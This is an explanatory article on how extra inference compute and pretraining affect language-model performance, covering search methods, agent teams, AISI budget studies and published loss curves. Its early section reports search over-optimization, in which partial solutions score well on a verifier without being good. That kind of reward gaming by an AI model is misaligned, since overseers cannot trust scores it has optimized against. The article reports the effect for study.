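In the experiments, beam search clearly beat independent sampling with small budgets but often did worse with budgets approaching 256 solutions. Lookahead search generally did worst for the compute it used. The likely reason is over-optimization, which also affects RLHF. A stronger search finds more partial solutions that score well without being good, and some of the top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive filler or had only one or two steps. The search also can't recover candidates it has dropped. If each round has a 5% chance of removing every correct candidate, the chance of losing them all within ten rounds is about 40%.

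### Matching the method to the question

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with more compute. On the next two it consistently beat independent sampling, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. The best way to use revision also depended on difficulty. Using all the compute to revise one answer worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and new attempts worked best on hard ones.

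Choosing the best method for each difficulty level greatly reduced the compute needed. With revisions, 64 answers produced this way did better than 256 independent ones, and with search, 16 nearly matched 64 independent ones. These figures leave out the compute used to measure each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest search budget tested. A practical system needs to estimate difficulty with much less compute, for example from the first few attempts. It could also stop as soon as several answers in a row agree.

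A later comparison, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), also reports that the best method depends on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no single method was always best. When they chose the best method for each compute budget, results kept improving as the budget grew.

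### 1.4 million attempts

The early experiments mostly used models that had not learned to reason at length. In August 2026, Hariri and colleagues published a much larger test with models that had learned to do so. They released 1,403,520 attempts so that others could try new rules for selecting an answer without generating the answers again. They applied each rule to the same stored answers, so differences between rules could not come from one rule getting luckier samples.

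In one part of the study, 20 model configurations each answered 120 competition mathematics problems 80 times. The median configuration solved 56.5% of problems with one attempt and 82.1% at least once in 80 attempts. It solved only 15.0% on every attempt, so it failed at least once on most of the problems it could solve.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the highest single-attempt accuracy, at 75.6%, and produced at least one right answer for 91.7% of problems in 80 attempts per problem. Voting raised accuracy only to 78.3%. Choosing the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability lowered it to 65.8%. High token probability was a poor guide to correctness, and more candidate answers created more chances to select a wrong one.

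Another part used 186 newer competition problems and a better selector. A Qwen3.6 model, which wasn't given the correct answers, scored each attempt separately on understanding of the problem, validity of the reasoning and whether that reasoning supported the conclusion. The table shows the results for 80 attempts per problem.

| Model | At least one attempt right | Selected answer right | Gap in points |
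|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 94.6% | 86.6% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 72.6% | 58.1% | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% | 11.8 |

On 8% to 16% of problems, the model had written a correct answer that the selector did not choose. The selector looks better on a common measure, having scored a right answer above a wrong one 87% of the time when both were drawn at random from the whole collection. But the two answers usually came from different problems, so part of that success may reflect which problems were easy. To choose a final answer, the selector has to rank 80 attempts at the same problem, many of which may share a convincing mistake.

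The results for gpt-oss also suggest that many short attempts are a poor substitute for longer reasoning. At low effort, 80 attempts left 27% of problems without a correct answer, compared with 6% at high effort. The comparison doesn't hold the number of tokens equal. However, 16% of the high-effort attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, so longer reasoning may help even more than these results show.

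Coverage means less on multiple-choice tests, where a model can guess. The study included 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge that usually offers about ten options. Random guessing would pick the right option at least once in 80 attempts 99.98% of the time. At high effort, gpt-oss did so on only 81.9% of questions, though its average accuracy was 45%. On 650 questions, all 80 attempts were wrong, so voting would also have given a wrong answer. The attempts on those questions were far from random.

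### Agents and teams of agents

Many tasks are too long for a single answer. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it act on its surroundings, for example by running code or searching the web. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the harness repeats a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result. The loop extends one line of reasoning, but each observation can add information from outside the model. A model can learn from an error message that its program is wrong, which it might not have noticed by rereading the code.

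Intermediate checks matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. If a test catches every failed step and the agent retries each of those steps once, it completes the task 99% of the time, with about 1% more work.

Teams of agents can use extra compute for more sampling and search. In September 2026, OpenAI used one to settle a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 100 agents first worked for 50 hours on an easier case, the related Euler equations. Both that article and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* report that OpenAI then put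 about 10,000 agents on the main problem. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI says it encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches. Its researchers later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. One of the groups given these prompts found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The separate groups worked like independent samples, sharing insights resembled a search that builds on the best partial answers, and Lean was an exact verifier.

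The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem and sent 2.7 million messages. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 per second if every agent worked the full 88 hours. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices, so the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. OpenAI executives put the cost at "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

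OpenAI has not reported what the same model could do with fewer agents, or with groups that never exchanged results. We therefore can't tell from the proof how much the number of agents, their cooperation and a stronger model each contributed.

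## How much do current models gain from more inference compute?

OpenAI's o1 drew wide attention in 2024 to inference scaling, which means spending more compute on the same task to get a better result. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, with a single attempt at each. Its score rose to 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 answers. The gain depended heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

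Three months later, an early version of OpenAI's o3 took ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. An attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens at both levels, so all the extra compute went into more attempts. OpenAI had trained this version on public ARC puzzles. The Decoder reported that the o3 released in April 2025, which was a different model, scored only 41% at low compute and 53% at medium. Scores on the ARC-AGI tests have since come close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

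### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of inference scaling usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that

score = a + b log₁₀ C

where C is the compute per question and b is the number of points gained with each tenfold increase. The line looks like steady progress, but each point costs more than the last.

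Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with 10,000 output tokens per question, and 10 more each time the token count increases tenfold. The table uses GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens and excludes the cost of input tokens.

| Tokens per question | Cost of 100 questions | Correct answers | Cost of each additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50 | 40 | – |
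| 100,000 | $500 | 50 | $45 |
| 1 million | $5,000 | 60 | $450 |
| 10 million | $50,000 | 70 | $4,500 |

In this example, each additional point raises the total bill by about 26%, which adds about $13 to a $50 bill and $13,000 to a $50,000 bill.

At the lower compute level, o3 solved about 76 of 100 ARC Prize puzzles for $2,680, or $35 each. The higher level cost $456,000 and solved about 12 more, at roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle. The score therefore rose by 5.3 points per tenfold increase in cost. ARC Prize based these costs on the price of the later o3-pro. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

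### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

The broadest controlled test of recent models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). These models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and both companies have released stronger ones since.

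The team ran every model on five benchmarks with the same simple harness. A run's budget covered all the tokens the model read or wrote, including earlier text it reread at each step. When the text in use passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the harness ended the run if three in a row were essentially the same. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each submission on whether it was right (or how many points it had earned). In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

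The table compares the largest budget in common use with the largest the team tested. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
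| TerminalBench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both rose only slightly, but for different reasons. On TerminalBench, the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual one, and scores were still rising at a good rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled and scores barely rose. Extra compute raises scores on both benchmarks much more at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two by about 25%.

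Models differed widely in how much they gained. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread between models was almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain in the table because it is based on 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data.

McFadyen's team also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 short hacking challenges, on which ten models had up to 50 million tokens per challenge. All ten were still improving when they reached the token limit. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

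### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as flat if the last doubling of the token budget raised the score at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By that rule, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens but were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, most curves flattened between the usual budget and 5 million tokens.

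Performance can level off as inference compute increases either because the model is stuck or because little of the task remains. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because it could get no further, whereas the newer Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

The rule is also sensitive to chance. One point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points per doubling, so a curve can count as rising because of two late successes in 500 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, or just one in 60 runs on FrontierMath. The exact point at which one model stops improving is therefore uncertain, though the large differences between benchmarks are reliable.

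Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier study of 19 open models, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They let each model answer once, with no length limit other than its context window, and estimated the FLOP it used. Accuracy rose quickly with compute and then flattened, below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on grade-school mathematics and at considerably more on contest mathematics and graduate-level science.

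But most of the points on those curves are different models, so the plateau partly reflects which models the team included. The results for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, are cleaner evidence because the team tested it at three effort settings.

| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
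| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

More reasoning helped most on the contest problems and didn't help beyond medium effort on the two easiest tests, where the model had little left to gain. The science questions fell in between, probably because many of them depend on facts that reasoning can't supply.

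Laber and colleagues varied difficulty more directly, by making the same kind of problem longer. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with length, as if each extra number in an addition problem added the same small risk of a fatal mistake. Doubling a model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long. If mistakes accumulate like this, a longer chain of thought helps only when the model uses some of it to find and correct them. They tested only models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which dates from January 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

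### Feedback and repeated answers

Much of the gain in the AISI study came from letting models answer the same question more than once. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 25.2 percentage points between the first submission and the last when models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro the difference was smaller, with gains of 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, presumably because a model can test its code by running it.

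People who ask a model an expert question usually don't know the answer, so they can't tell it when to keep trying. The lower figure is the relevant one for them, and even that is optimistic. The study counts a run as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Its curves show coverage, which is how often at least one submission is correct, so someone still has to identify the correct one.

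HealthBench scores rose 14 points with repeated submissions but barely improved when the token budget was raised above 16,000. These results are compatible because nearly all the improvement came within three submissions, and three short medical answers probably fit within 16,000 tokens. After that, models mostly repeated themselves. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, over 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

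McFadyen's team also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. At the largest budgets, splitting raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where the team counted any above-median score as a success. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the chance by only about 3 points. Splitting started to help at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that has to read a large code base and run its tests needs millions of tokens to finish one attempt, so ten agents with a tenth of the budget each may all fail.

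### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. A task of average difficulty was about 63 percentage points more likely to be within reach of the newest model than the oldest on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking challenges and 25 on TerminalBench, but only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reductions in token use were less consistent. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on hacking challenges they could solve and about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

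Splitting the budget also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. They seem to be better at recovering from a bad start, which makes starting over less useful.

Testing models with a small token budget can make progress look slower than it is. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, warned that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI has since measured how the budget affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking challenges, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, raised the best models' horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released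 over the preceding year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Current models gain from more inference compute mainly because long tasks need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with a lot of scatter. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that was making good progress on one of them scores zero, the same as a model that could not start it.

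Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible causes of rising inference bills. Models may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task, or they may be doing larger tasks that would also cost more if a person did them. Only the first is inference scaling in the strict sense. AISI's time horizons mix the two, because a larger budget allows more retries on short tasks and also makes long tasks possible.

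### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers say a model is overthinking when it keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped helping. They call it inverse scaling when accuracy falls as compute rises. McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025), which constructed tasks where accuracy falls in this way. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to be distracted by these details.

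A simple calculation shows how rechecking can help on hard questions but hurt on easy ones. Suppose that each time a model rechecks an answer, it has a 5% chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one and a 10% chance of changing a wrong answer to a right one. After many rechecks, its accuracy settles at 10/(10 + 5), or 67%, wherever it started. If the model initially got 30% of hard questions and 90% of easy questions right, rechecking would more than double its accuracy on the hard questions but lower it to 67% on the easy ones.

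Length alone is poor evidence of overthinking. In tests by Prucs and colleagues, nearly all models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. But hard questions take longer and also produce more mistakes, so this would happen even if every extra token helped. To show that length causes errors, a test must give the same model the same questions and change only how long it reasons. Comparing the effort settings of gpt-oss-20b comes close to this. Going from medium to high effort lowered its score by 0.2 points on MATH-500 (one question out of 500) and by 0.5 points on GSM8K, drops so small that they could easily be due to chance.

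The effect persists in some newer models. McFadyen's team limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at about that length. When the team counted only a run's first or last submission instead of its best one, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a working solution kept it. This suggests that models abandon right answers mainly when they can't check them.

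There is less evidence about the latest models. For each test, OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's best score at any effort setting, so the published figures would not show whether the highest setting did worse than a lower one.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a more basic limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy versions, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Close to that point, the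 reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every one, so solutions to large versions could not fit within the output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the models still got a zero on them. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

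The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about output length explains only part of the failure. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens. That is well within the limit of about 64,000, yet the models were already largely failing at that size.

Accumulated small errors are a better explanation. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, it solves seven disks (127 moves) 53% of the time and ten disks 0.6% of the time. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks. This also fits the exponential decline that Laber's team measured. It doesn't explain the most interesting result in Apple's paper, that the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

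None of the newer studies repeats Apple's test on current models. But agents now work through tasks that take tens of millions of tokens, and Quanta Magazine reported that a team of OpenAI's agents has solved the Navier–Stokes problem. So whatever limit Apple measured in 2025 was not a general limit on how far a model can reason.

### Scores without a stated budget

McFadyen and colleagues looked at how 61 sources, mostly developers' announcements, papers and leaderboards, described their tests on these benchmarks. Forty-two sources omitted the token budget, 34 omitted the number of times the model had tried each task, and 28 omitted the number of answers the model could submit.

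When a score is reported without its inference budget, readers can't tell how the model would do with a different budget. It might have scored higher with more compute, or the developer might have used a very large budget, in which case a customer paying for ordinary use will get worse results. This matters most when comparing models. OpenAI's table gives 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. That 7.8-point gap is smaller than the average gain AISI found from a larger budget on the version of the exam without tools. The difference between the models may well be real, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish it.

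Some evaluators now account for inference budgets when they test models or report scores. After the o3 result, ARC Prize began to require cost figures alongside scores. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude the $456,000 version of o3. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, above which a larger budget no longer extends what a model can do.

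The choice of token budget matters most when a test is meant to show that a model is not dangerous. No model could complete The Last Ones, an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the tested models could carry out the attack. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit for runs on this test of about $80, which an attacker could easily afford.

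## Did pretraining stop producing better models?

In late 2024, while o1 was drawing attention to inference compute, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs had begun to disappoint their developers. GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception a few months later seemed to confirm this. Outsiders could not check the claim until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their base models' losses.

### The reports of late 2024

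Understanding AI collected the main reports that December. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini fell short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was late. Anthropic had promised that model for 2024 and then removed the promise from its website. In the Bloomberg article, quoted by Willison (2024), a spokesperson called the removal a marketing decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned to release the model but would not give a date.

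The models that companies released were consistent with this. The mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the older and larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks and was priced at $15 per million output tokens instead of $75. Google described its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro as roughly equal to the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra. No laboratory had released a much bigger model that was dramatically better.

The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as much as expected for its size, and that Anthropic was using it to help train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

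Ilya Sutskever gave his speech about "peak data" the same month. In a podcast Lee published as *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, co-host Dean Ball took the speech to mean that the pretraining era was over. Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, objected that Sutskever had said only that pretraining "as we know it" was ending.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

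OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model, and at $150 per million output tokens it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI reported at launch that it scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 87.3%. Many reviewers liked GPT-4.5's writing and general knowledge but thought the improvement small for the price.

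GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used far more than the one before. This is good evidence that OpenAI had stopped putting its extra compute into pretraining, but weaker evidence that more pretraining would have failed, because the company may have found a cheaper way to improve its models.

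### OpenAI's losses

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal to limit development by that measure. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

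The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from Pachocki's post. The other values and the capability scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability score |
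|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the losses barely changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, still had a loss close to GPT-4's, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, which it described as close to GPT-5.6 Sol.

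Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Much of the earlier decline came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In the two years between GPT-4 and o3, log-perplexity fell by only about 0.008.

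From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, perplexity fell from 2.48 to 2.14, and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 40% to 47%. These small differences per token multiply over a passage. Across 100 tokens of code, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the real text a probability about 1.6 million times as high as GPT-4o does (e^(100 × 0.143)).

The size of this advance depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach, which nobody knows. If that floor were 0.6, GPT-6.2 Astra would have removed nearly half of GPT-4o's avoidable loss, and if it were 0.3, about a quarter. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, with model size and data growing together, the larger reduction would take about 35 times as much compute and the smaller one 4.5 times as much. These multiples are only a rough guide, because the formula describes ordinary text and older methods.

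Pachocki links falling loss to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. On this account, the reasoning models depended on earlier progress in pretraining. thezvi accepts the history but notes that it does not show how much of the jump in mathematics came from lower loss, since many other things improved at the same time.

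### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). But pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so ranking these two models by loss alone would put them in the wrong order.

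The same numbers are also evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped working. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, so comparing them roughly isolates the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. Some of that gain may have come from better post-training, but the larger pretraining run had produced a better model. The gain was smaller than the 15.5 points that o1 had already achieved with no improvement in loss.

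Meanwhile, overall progress sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, while OpenAI's loss was flat. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

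In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall 4 to 10 times faster, according to a METR finding reported by 机器之心, but the capability index showed no comparable acceleration. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain on the index.

### Anthropic's losses

Kaplan also published the losses of Anthropic's models. They are far lower than OpenAI's because the two companies use different test text and different tokenizers, so losses can be compared only within each company's series. The capability scores are on the same scale as before, though Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 in November 2026, although 机器之心 dates it to September in one place.

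| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
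| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models improved by 10.5 points with no visible change in loss, the same pattern as with GPT-4o and o3. The largest gain came with Claude 3.7, the first of the three to reason at length. The internal model of August 2026 and Fable 5.2 differ by 3.6 points with almost the same loss, so later training still has a noticeable effect.

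Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower loss than Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price. If price roughly tracks model size, Anthropic improved its pretraining in 2024 without making the model bigger. In this case, better pretraining, perhaps helped by text written by larger models, produced the kind of smaller model that looked at the time like a retreat from pretraining.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, compared with a factor of seven at OpenAI. These figures are less dramatic than the steep fall in 2026 that 机器之心 describes.

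Between early 2025 and November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16%, from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the loss of Anthropic's fell by 15%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. Anthropic had achieved two-thirds of its reduction by April 2026, when OpenAI's loss had only just begun to fall. The comparison is crude because the percentages come from different tests, but it suggests that part of the long flat stretch was particular to OpenAI.

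### Could the flat years be a measurement error?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this, considers it possible but unlikely.

A change of tokenizer could have hidden some early progress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o a newer one, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the difference. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and tokens that contain more text are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. Microsoft has proposed reporting loss per byte of text, which avoids this problem. But the tokenizer change can only affect the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so it can't explain why the loss stayed flat for the next year and a half.

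Newer models may also score better because they have seen more code like the OpenAI code used in the test. OpenAI warns that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what those models had trained on. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on its own code would fall faster than the loss on novels or legal opinions. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small, but this is a less serious problem. Every model faces the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores together and leave most of the trend intact.

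The training schedule can also affect the measured loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss would encourage this, but ordinary changes in training method could distort comparisons of loss over time in the same way.

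Measurement problems may therefore have exaggerated both the flatness and the later fall, but they are unlikely to have created the whole pattern. The pattern matches what outsiders knew about OpenAI's training runs, and Anthropic's separate measurements also show loss falling well below its early 2025 level.

### Chips, cost and the appeal of post-training

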